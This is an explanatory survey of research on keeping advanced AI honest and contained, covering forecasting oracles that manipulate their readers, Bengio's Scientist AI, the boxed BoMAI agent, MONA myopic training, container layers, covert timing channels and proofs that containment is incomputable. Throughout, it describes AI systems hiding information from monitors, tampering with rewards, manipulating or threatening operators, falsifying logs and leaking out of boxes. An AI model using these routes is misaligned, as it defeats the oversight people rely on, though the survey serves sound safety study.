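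Researchers have found training methods that lead to honest forecasts. Developers can compare each forecast with the result it produced, treat that result as fixed, and adjust the next forecast towards it. In the bank example, a system whose first forecast is below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, and the system does not pick between them to improve its score. But whether the bank suffers a run may depend on where training happened to begin.

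Another way to handle a forecast's influence on its readers is to ask the oracle what would happen under each action they might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains why this also gives a single oracle a reason to lie. Suppose a manager will choose whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance and project B a 25% chance. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, the manager chooses A and its average score is about −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance and reports B honestly, the manager chooses B and the average rises to about −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

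Hudson proposes using at least two oracles and scoring each by how much it outperforms the others. A project that is easy to predict helps every oracle equally, so none gains by steering the manager towards it. Hudson proves that the manager then chooses the best project if the oracles know the true probabilities and the manager relies on the most favourable forecast for each option. In a toy environment, this training also eliminated manipulation that models had already learned. The oracles cannot all improve their scores by colluding, because the scores always add up to the same total. They could still collude to be released if they valued something other than the score.

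Hudson also identifies ways a system could start steering events without being explicitly rewarded for it. Developers might keep the versions that do best in the market, or the system might compare possible forecasts by their expected scores. A system trained only on historical data could start exploiting its influence once it is in use and has learned that people respond to its forecasts.

### Scientist AI

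Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid building a system that pursues a score. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part produces theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Because they accept that an oracle can influence the world through its readers, they propose that the system learn from a fixed set of data and keep no memory between questions. Its users could also ask how likely an event would be if the answer had no effect, for example because someone deleted it at once.

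This is the same question the counterfactual oracle is asked, but no answers are actually erased, so users don't lose any. However, the assumption has to be consistent with the system's other knowledge. If the system considers the imagined situation impossible, the probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. A system with a hidden goal could use that freedom to influence people, so Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting such questions.

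Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, released by Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. They require the training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers must never reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happened after people used its answers. They also want to label most training text as something a particular person wrote, so that the system treats a claim as evidence to explain and does not learn to imitate its author.

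Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this predictor can estimate what will happen if people read its answer. If several forecasts would each be accurate once published, such as a 10% and a 90% chance of a run in the bank example, separate software chooses between them using rules that people have written and can inspect. The same software uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of certain harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software gives no answer.

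The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

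These numbers are only illustrative. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a disaster would require many coordinated errors, and that C should be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. The theorem does not prove either claim. One mistaken belief that affected thousands of answers at once could produce the errors needed for a disaster more easily than Bengio and colleagues expect. They also leave out misuse, harm from honest mistakes, and agents that developers build on top of the predictor. They specify what data labelling must achieve but do not provide a finished method for doing it.

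Critics doubt that the system could be as passive as its designers hope. In the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, one reader of the 2025 proposal thought a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself. The designers more or less concede this in the 2026 version, since a system that predicts the effects of its own answers needs some idea of its place in the world. The system's safety depends on its training giving it no reason to use that knowledge to steer events.

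*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that a system could respond to a question about curing cancer with a plan that includes building a dangerous agent. The check on harmful answers is meant to stop this, but it works only if the predictor foresees the danger. The post also argues that a system cannot discover causes without taking its own actions. This objection is less convincing, because in the 2025 proposal people run experiments that the system suggests and add the results to its data. But working through people would be slower, and the post predicts that Bengio's team will fall behind laboratories that let their systems explore freely.

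Most companies want agents, and a predictor does not do their work for them. The podcast host Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, says Bengio now believes developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the design may be less sound in practice than in theory and may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor the more limited role of supervising an agent. If the agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the consequences before anyone approved it. The paper combines these forecasts with independent verification and controls on what the agent can do, so the agent would still need some containment.

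## Boxed Myopic AI, an agent with nothing to gain outside the room

Bengio and his colleagues want a system that pursues no score. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) instead describes an agent that pursues a score inside a specially designed room. The agent, called Boxed Myopic AI or BoMAI, tries to collect as much reward as it can in its current episode only, and the room keeps it from affecting anything outside until that episode ends.

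### The room and the four-step argument

An operator enters a room with one door and starts an episode, which locks the door. At each step BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. She can leave at any time by pressing a button, which ends the episode and then opens the door. BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step, so if she leaves after 12 steps of a 20-step episode, it can earn at most 12 points instead of 20. If she doesn't press the button, the episode ends when it reaches a time limit.

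Cohen and colleagues argue from this setup in four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then it has received all the reward that the episode will give.
4. Affecting the outside world therefore cannot help it get more of the reward it is maximising.

They call such an agent *unambitious*. By the decision rule for escape attempts, it never has a reason to try.

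The argument depends on both the walls and the short horizon. Without the walls, an agent that cared only about the next hour would still leave if it could take over the operator's keyboard within that hour and type its own rewards. Even in a perfect room, an agent that cared about next week's rewards could persuade today's operator to do something outside that would raise them. BoMAI learns from earlier episodes but gives no weight to rewards in later ones.

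The operator is there to judge tasks that need a person's judgment, such as constructing a good argument, and not to act as a guard. For simpler tasks, an automatic program could give the rewards.

Cohen and colleagues also sketch a building in which the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and another concrete box with a metal cage around it. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, where she can see the screen but cannot touch the hardware, and she types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole structure with her inside. Cohen and colleagues consider this less dangerous than working as a coal miner or an astronaut, and think a nation or a large company could afford it. They also ask whether she could signal by blocking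 neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years. They worry more about vibrations through the solid support that holds up the glass box, which they propose to damp and then mask with noise.

### How the agent learns and plans

BoMAI starts with an enormous set of *world-models*. Each is a program that predicts what the operator will type, and what reward she will give, after any series of outputs. Each model ν has a starting weight *w*(ν), and BoMAI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as its history *h* grows:

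*w*(ν | *h*) = *w*(ν) × P(*h* | ν) / P(*h*).

P(*h* | ν) is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and P(*h*) is the weighted average of that probability over all the models. At the start of an episode, BoMAI takes the single most probable model and looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ,

where *m* is the number of steps in the episode. The sum ends at *m*, and this is all that makes the agent myopic.

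An agent that always followed its best plan might never discover a better one, so in some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the outputs. The probability of this is

*p* = min(1, η × IG).

IG, the *expected information gain*, measures how much BoMAI expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor to change if the mentor takes over, and η is a constant. Suppose BoMAI gives two world-models a probability of 1/2 each, and one episode with the mentor would settle which is right. The expected gain is ln 2, or about 0.69, so with η = 0.5 the mentor takes over 35% of the time. Once BoMAI is 99% sure of one model, the expected gain falls to 0.056 and the mentor takes over about 3% of the time.

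In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the design, Cohen explains why he avoided letting BoMAI choose its own experiments. A sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this was not a hidden way to earn reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's role dies away. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the mentor takes over in episode *i*, then

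E[*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …] < ∞.

BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. But the mentor may never become completely unnecessary. If *p*ᵢ were 1/*i*, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the mentor would still take over about 7 times in the first thousand episodes and 14 times in the first million.

They also prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit. For any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. They call BoMAI human-level because this holds whatever task earns the reward. They expect it to do far better than people, who don't learn everything they could from what they observe, but they present this as speculation. Both theorems assume that the true world is among BoMAI's world-models and that the mentor's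 actual way of acting is among its models of the mentor.

### Why the agent must also believe that the outside is useless

The four-step argument is about what is true, but BoMAI acts on what its chosen world-model predicts. In reality, all the rewards are fixed when the door opens, but BoMAI's computer stores them in memory that somebody could change later.

BoMAI could therefore believe either that its reward is the number the operator types or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both theories predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so BoMAI can't learn from that experience which one is true. But its plans would depend on which one it believed. If it believed the memory theory, it might trick the operator into starting a process after she left the room that would set the stored rewards to their maximum. It would then have a reason to influence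 the outside world even though it cared only about the current episode.

Cohen and colleagues address this with the starting weights. Each of their world-models has a working memory limited to ℓ cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A model whose rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving has to compute those events before it outputs the rewards, so that computation must fit in the limited memory. A model based on the typed reward can keep the outside world frozen during the episode and update it afterward. The starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so models that need more memory start with less weight. With β = 1/10, a model that needs six extra cells starts with a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have, and it never recovers that weight if its predictions are no better.

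The safety result depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the *Space Requirements Assumption*. They call a world-model *benign* if its rewards for an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate model does. Given this, they prove that

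lim (β → 0) P(from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

With a harsh enough memory penalty, BoMAI very probably becomes unambitious eventually and stays that way. The proof shows that if the penalty leaves the true model with more than 1,000 times the combined starting weight of all the models that need more memory, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to one of those models for ever is below 1 in 1,000.

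The penalty also slows learning, because the true model itself needs a lot of memory to represent a room with a person in it. A small β therefore gives the true model a very small starting weight, and BoMAI needs more evidence to identify it. A smaller starting weight also loosens the limit on the mentor's involvement.

The assumption is plausible for a model that tracks the outside world in addition to everything in the room. But a dangerous model might need to represent much less. If modeling the operator slightly less accurately saved a few cells of memory, the model could use them for one crude prediction about the outside, such as that someone will later edit the stored rewards. The assumption rules this out for models that are accurate enough, but nobody has proved it.

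Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public ranking of agents for simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they compared the number of values that describe the simulated world with the width of the narrowest neural network used by an agent that scored above the median. A pendulum task with 3 values needed a network 8 units wide, while the hardest walking task, with 24 values, needed 1,600. An easier walking task also has 24 values but needed only 400, so part of the trend probably reflects difficulty rather than the size of the world. They do not claim to have settled the matter, and they suggest that a better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it.

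### Before the limit, and on a real computer

Nobody can say how many episodes BoMAI would need to become unambitious. A commenter on the earlier version pointed out that a guarantee about the limit is weaker than it looks, because an agent that tampered with its memory ten times and then stopped for ever would satisfy it, and one attempt might be enough for a disaster. Even without special starting weights, an agent can act on a false belief about its memory only finitely many times, because doing so will show it that the belief is false. Cohen replied that he had looked for a design whose eventual safety did not rely on dangerous behaviour along the way.

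Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe much earlier. It would soon notice that opening the door early brings no more reward, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. They expect it to learn this simple fact long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world, which it never observes directly. This order seems likely for an agent that starts with no knowledge. But a language model has been trained on much of what people have written about the outside world before its first episode, so the argument would not apply to a boxed system built from one.

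BoMAI itself will never run, because it would have to simulate the entire world, along with a vast number of alternatives, and consider every possible series of outputs. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, the theoretical procedure for perfect play in games such as chess, which people had to understand before they could build practical game-playing programs. In the forum discussion, Cohen accepted that every shortcut would need a separate check, because an approximate search might introduce new goals.

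### What the operator carries out

BoMAI earns reward for answers that satisfy the operator before she leaves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that such answers look good to a person but may not be good. Another objection on the forum concerns an operator who describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If the truthful answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by saying no, because she would otherwise leave and it would get nothing for the rest of the episode.

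Some tasks avoid this problem because a machine can score them inside the room. For the others, Cohen suggests visiting the room repeatedly. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it outside, and return better able to judge the next one. He and his co-authors argue that an unambitious agent's deceptions are not dangerous, so people can adjust the setup until it works, as they do with ordinary software.

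Unlike the oracle that slips extra transistors into a chip, BoMAI has no reason to hide functions in its designs, since they could start working only after its episode had ended. But it could still cause harmful side effects, which it has no reason to avoid. Wei Dai argued that an agent might earn the highest reward by persuading its operator of a worldview that makes her generous towards it. She might then spread that view to other people, and it could do lasting damage although BoMAI never aimed at anything beyond the room. Cohen replied that surprising outcomes of this size are unlikely unless something is optimising for them.

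Dai's worry becomes more serious if operators respond to manipulation by blocking that form of it and trying again, because they run the risk with every new attempt. They would run it only once if they abandoned the design the first time it manipulated someone.

BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that it can act outside only through her, so she can defeat the threat by doing nothing after she leaves the room. This defence works if she recognises the threat, but she must give up what she learned in that episode. She also might not know which of her ordinary actions would carry out the threat.

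### Two variants from 2021

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) give a complete formula for the starting weights, which the earlier paper had left partly open, and prove that this formula meets the conditions of their theorems. They also describe two variants meant to produce correct answers instead of merely convincing ones.

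In one variant, two agents in the room argue for "yes" and "no", and the operator decides who wins. Other researchers had already proposed such debates, but without a box either agent would gain by seizing enough power outside to fix the verdict. In the sealed room, both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that each agent will expose the other's false arguments. In the earlier forum discussion, a critic noted that a debater about to lose could warn the operator that the other side was manipulating her and that she must stop reading, a warning she could not check without reading more.

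The other variant rewards the agent for improving the operator's forecasts. At the end of an episode, she states how likely some event is, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happens. The outcome is known only later, so the agent estimates it from a log of past events, which it treats as something its actions cannot change. This variant still needs the box, because otherwise the agent could score higher by replacing the operator with a more accurate forecaster. The agent may also ignore the operator's question. Cohen remarked of an early form of the idea that someone who asks about curing cancer might get a lesson in economics, because that would improve her forecasts more.

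### Training a myopic system

BoMAI is myopic because its formula contains no later rewards. Developers of neural networks cannot write in a goal this way and can only choose which behavior to reward in training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind of what happens when that reward is short-sighted.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to prepare a trick in one step and benefit from it in a later one. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be in future. The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and the overseer's approval, but none to influence later states or rewards.

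In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its tone. It summarised the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the harsher tone as a reason to reject. With MONA, it did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

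Another test resembles tampering with stored rewards. In a small grid world with two boxes, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent did not block the camera.

MONA's benefit depended on keeping real results out of the approval. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. MONA also does not prevent one-step tricks, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. An escape that takes only one action and raises the immediate reward would be such a trick, so MONA cannot replace the walls of BoMAI's room.

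It also does not guarantee that the trained model is myopic, since a model can acquire goals that its training never rewarded, as the agent that collected keys did. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training. The loan results fit MONA's prediction, but the loan task had only two steps, too few to show whether a model had acquired longer plans of its own.

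Myopic training also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who could not see its value would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025 and advised monitoring them more closely first.

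## What isolation can and cannot guarantee

BoMAI's lack of incentive to act outside its room depends on the room keeping everything in until the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues imagined using vacuums, concrete and explosives to ensure this. Most developers have ordinary computers and security software, and staff who want to get on with their work, so it matters how much protection is possible under these conditions.

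### The layers of a container

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy suggest building containers for testing AI mostly from existing tools. Most of their proposals fall into five groups.

| Layer | What it protects against | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation, with no link to outside networks | The AI reaching the internet directly | Nobody adds a link, and the hardware gives off no usable signal |
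| Software boundaries | The AI reading or changing files, programs and devices outside its own area | The software that enforces the boundary has no exploitable flaw |
| Restricted channels | Persuasion, hidden messages, and the AI learning about its box | The designers know every channel, and whatever they let through is harmless |
| Tripwires | An escape attempt that nobody notices | The AI cannot see or alter them, and people act on the alarm |
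| Rules for operators | Release by mistake, through trickery or on purpose | People keep to the rules, even under stress |

Developers may undo even physical isolation, which seems the safest of these, by connecting the computer to get round a technical problem. Shielding against radio emissions exists, though few people outside the military use it. *The AGI Containment Problem* adds that disconnecting a computer does nothing to make test results trustworthy. A disconnected AI might still falsify the logs its developers rely on, or alter the hardware so that something survives into the next test. A container therefore also has to protect the logs and return the machine to a clean state after each test. Developers should be able to repeat a run exactly so that they can study any odd behaviour.

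Software boundaries include virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones, and operating-system features that limit what a program may use. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major product they looked at had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that humans are capable of finding, but they saw no reason to expect any of these products to hold against an intelligence greater than ours. Large AI systems are also harder to confine than most software, because they run on many connected machines and on graphics chips whose control software needs deep access to the hardware.

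Channels into the box matter as much as channels out. Babcock and colleagues would keep an AI from learning about its researchers, its containment software, or psychology and salesmanship. This is easier than keeping secrets from an ordinary attacker, because the researchers choose everything the AI learns from. But an AI meant to learn what people value needs information about people, which would also help it manipulate them. A language model trained on a large part of human writing has already been exposed to most of what Babcock and colleagues would withhold.

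A tripwire can detect technical signs, such as code running where it should not, or signs in the AI's plans, such as an intention to deceive. Like other monitoring, tripwires weaken the incentive to escape. If the developers shut the system down at the first alarm, they also stop it from building on partial progress toward escape. But developers who get too many false alarms may ignore the tripwire or switch it off.

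Only a few people need to deal with a boxed AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. The rules are harder to enforce on everyone else. An employee might release the AI for ideological reasons, or a technician who has never heard of the project might plug in a cable without knowing why it matters.

### Combining layers, and paying for them

Because any containment layer may have an undiscovered flaw, Babcock and colleagues recommend nesting several different layers, so that an AI must get through the inner ones to reach the outer one. If three layers each fail against one attempt in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail against one attempt in a thousand.

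A shared weakness would remove most of this benefit, as it would with several copies of one oracle. For instance, one careless administrator might hold the passwords for every layer. Babcock and colleagues advise combining different types of mechanisms, because mechanisms of the same type tend to have similar limitations.

They also sort the mechanisms by how much effort they add. *Light* containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. *Medium* containment noticeably slows the work but keeps the total effort within the same order of magnitude, for example by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. *Heavy* containment severely limits what the AI can do or how fast it can run, for example by letting it answer only a few yes-or-no questions.

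Laboratories in a race are unlikely to accept heavy containment, because it would make them fall behind. Even a measure that is only annoying can fail if a researcher disables it to finish an experiment. Light containment is still worth having, because a group may build a dangerous AI before realising it, and by then the AI is already running in whatever container the group normally uses.

### Simulated worlds, encryption and formal proof

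Chalmers suggested keeping advanced AI systems in simulated worlds until people understood how they behave. Babcock and colleagues count this as medium containment if the AI only interacts with a simulation. They would count it as heavy containment if the AI's whole computation took place inside the simulated world and someone could prove that this world revealed nothing important about ours. They doubt that anyone can prove this. Nobody knows how much a very intelligent system could infer from a few clues. Yudkowsky has speculated that it would need only a tiny amount of data, while Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, thinks it would need a great deal of gradual observation.

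Following Chalmers, Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that an AI in a perfect simulation can't solve real problems because it knows nothing about the real world. Developers could still learn something about its character, provided it would behave the same way once it knew where it was.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. Suppose a clerk has to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. The owner of the numbers adds a secret number to each, say 100 and 200, and gives the clerk 105 and 207. The clerk returns 312, and the owner subtracts 300 to get 12. Homomorphic encryption extends this idea to much more complicated calculations.

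A computer running an AI this way would handle only scrambled data, even if the AI behaved badly, and nobody could read the AI's answer without the key. This works only if the encryption is secure, the key stays away from the AI, and the person who decodes the answer treats it as cautiously as any other oracle's. Babcock and colleagues class the method as heavy containment because it takes far more computing than working with ordinary data. Developers also cannot monitor the AI's plans while it runs unless they use the key.

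*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers have used it for safety-critical work such as train scheduling, but only on highly restricted programs and inputs. That restriction is its main drawback, along with the labour of writing the specification and the proof.

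Developers could verify the much smaller program that confines the AI instead of the AI itself. They could prove, for example, that no request from inside the box can open a network connection. The proof would hold for any program in the box, including one that nobody understands.

### Covert channels

A proof that a box is secure applies only to a model of the box, which specifies what the machine can do and what an observer can see. If the real machine has a feature the model leaves out, the box can leak even though the proof is correct. A *covert channel* is a route that carries information although nobody designed it to. Lampson described such leaks in 1973.

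*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) models a program that knows one secret bit and publishes a series of numbers. The program counts as confidential if the series would be the same for both values of the bit. The model deliberately ignores time, so a program can meet this definition and still leak the bit. For example, it could publish the same three numbers either way, but leave one second between them when the bit is 0 and two seconds when it is 1. Anyone who timed the numbers could then work out the bit.

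Such programs can arise without anyone intending a leak. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and tested whether each had published the same series for both values of the bit after a fixed number of steps. At the longest setting, 5,434 confidential programs failed the test, all because they published the same endless series at different speeds in their two runs. These failures were errors by his definition, but an observer with a clock could have told the two runs apart.

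Designers who discover a timing leak can add time to the formal model and make the box release its output at fixed intervals. Babcock and colleagues also suggest adding noise to outputs to remove hidden messages. Each of these measures closes a route that somebody has thought of, but the model might still omit others, such as the computer's power consumption. A proof covers only the routes in the model, so it cannot establish that the model includes every route.

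Even a covert channel that leaks only one bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day, enough for about 10,800 characters of text. That would be a serious failure for a box built to protect a secret. But an AI trying to influence the outside world can use the leak only if someone or something outside notices the signal and acts on it. A covert channel is therefore most dangerous when the AI has a helper outside, such as a spy or another AI system.

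### The proof that containment is incomputable

Engineers can keep reducing leaks, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof relies on the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program called Halt could do this. We could then write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. G runs for ever if Halt returns yes, and stops otherwise. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt returns, so Halt is wrong about G and no such program can exist.

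Alfonseca and colleagues then define a checker, Harm(R, D), where R is the program to be checked and D is its input. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. Harm returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. It must always finish with the correct answer and harm nobody while computing it. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.

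To show that Harm cannot exist, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and does two things:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It carries out HarmHumans(), an operation that certainly harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops. The first step harms nobody, because T is a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that has no contact with the outside world. Therefore

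Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone who had Harm could tell, for any program and input, whether the program stops, by checking whether the corresponding HaltHarm is harmful. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle gives an example of how harmless such a program can look. The program checks each even number from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test that people could realistically run. To certify it as safe, a checker would have to prove the conjecture.

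To get from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input. Predicting whether such a machine will do harm would then mean predicting what every possible program will do, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

### What the proof leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. This definition is about predicting harm, whereas a box works by isolating the machine. Despite the paper's title, then, the proof does not show that a superintelligence could get out of a box. They begin by supposing that people have contained a superintelligence perfectly, and ask whether experts could then verify that it was harmless enough to release.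 The proof also assumes that isolation works, since its first step is safe only because an isolated Turing machine cannot hurt anyone. A physical computer may be less well isolated than a Turing machine, but that is the problem of covert channels, which is unrelated to the halting problem.

The result therefore applies to the gatekeeper's decision, not to the isolation itself. It rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A more cautious checker could refuse any program it could not verify, which would stop every harmful program but also block some harmless ones.

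Pérez-Acle shows that every such checker must block some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for evidence that the checker will approve it, and does something forbidden if it finds any. If the checker approved this program, the program would be unsafe, so a reliable checker never approves it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe even though the checker blocks it. The program needs to be only slightly longer than the checker.

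A cautious checker would block more ordinary programs under some rules than under others. Among 483,641 very short programs, Pérez-Acle's cautious methods could certify 98.2% under a rule against performing a forbidden operation. Under the confidentiality rule they could certify only 42.6%, even leaving out programs whose true status he could not determine. Some existing software, such as an operating-system component called the eBPF verifier, admits only extension programs it can prove safe, even though this means rejecting some safe ones.

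Another option is to give every program a time limit. A checker can then run the program in isolation until the time is up to see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this. A program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that came before the deadline would be wrong. It is then just as quick to run the program in a sandbox and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it.

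Hard cases were rare among the random programs. About 1.6% of the programs performed the forbidden operation, and running each one for 128 steps was enough to catch every known case. But every checker that stopped early gave the wrong answer on a program written to defeat it. An AI that had a reason to leave its box might write programs more like these than like the random ones.

### Whether a useful AI could be predictable

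*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that developers need to judge only the particular program they are building, not arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

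One of the examples in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper now supports this objection. A *busy beaver* is the simple machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. For five states, the best known candidate wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had been able to prove that about 40 other machines never stop. No general method can identify the busy beaver for every number of states, yet in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state machines and proved that the candidate could not be beaten.

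In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue from this kind of result that, since nobody can check an arbitrary model after building it, developers should choose designs that guarantee good behaviour from the start. This includes a guarantee that the model always stops after a finite number of steps. A checker could in principle run such a model to the end, though the model could still do harm before it stops.

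Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion to restrict the AI and answer that restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. People would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input and a language that can express any computation. CSER replies that a system can solve these particular problems without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any computation, but we can often predict what people will do because they have reasons for the computations they choose.

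CSER's reply shows that the proof does not make useful AI unpredictable in principle. As CSER acknowledges, this is much less reassuring in practice, because a complex system can have consequences that nobody foresees, even if they are predictable in principle. Today's large models are hard to predict because of their size and the way training shapes them, and these difficulties don't depend on the halting problem.

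Isolating a program also doesn't require predicting what it will do. Operating systems already keep programs apart this way, and CSER notes that researchers have formally verified that one operating system was correctly implemented. A verified barrier can therefore enforce a precise rule, such as a ban on network connections, against a program of any complexity. A ban on harm is too imprecise to enforce this way. The barrier can block a connection when the program requests one, but harm may begin months later, when somebody follows the program's advice.

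Fox's more technical objection concerns Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, if it depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. It implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Fox argues that containment also depends on how a machine works. One machine might write a secret in its working memory and erase it before answering, while another gives the same answer without writing the secret down. Anyone who could watch the memory would learn the secret only from the first machine. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that depend on such differences, so Fox thinks the question is still open.

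The objection has limited force because properties that depend on a machine's inner workings can also be undecidable. Fox agrees that harm is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, and he suspects that containment is undecidable even under his own definition. He bases this suspicion partly on the AI-box role-play games, but those are evidence about how well people resist persuasion, which has no bearing on whether a particular algorithm exists.

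### The claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible, and that in the best case the chance of misjudging a machine could be made arbitrarily small, though never zero. They point out that people already run billions of programs, including phone apps, without proof that these are safe. They doubt that we can rely on the same practical safety with a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

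In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that nobody can fully control advanced AI by any method, including limiting its abilities or shaping its motives. He thinks people could at best have "Safer AI", which would not be enough when a failure could end humanity. He also notes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, though computer scientists usually check that a problem is not impossible before investing in a solution.

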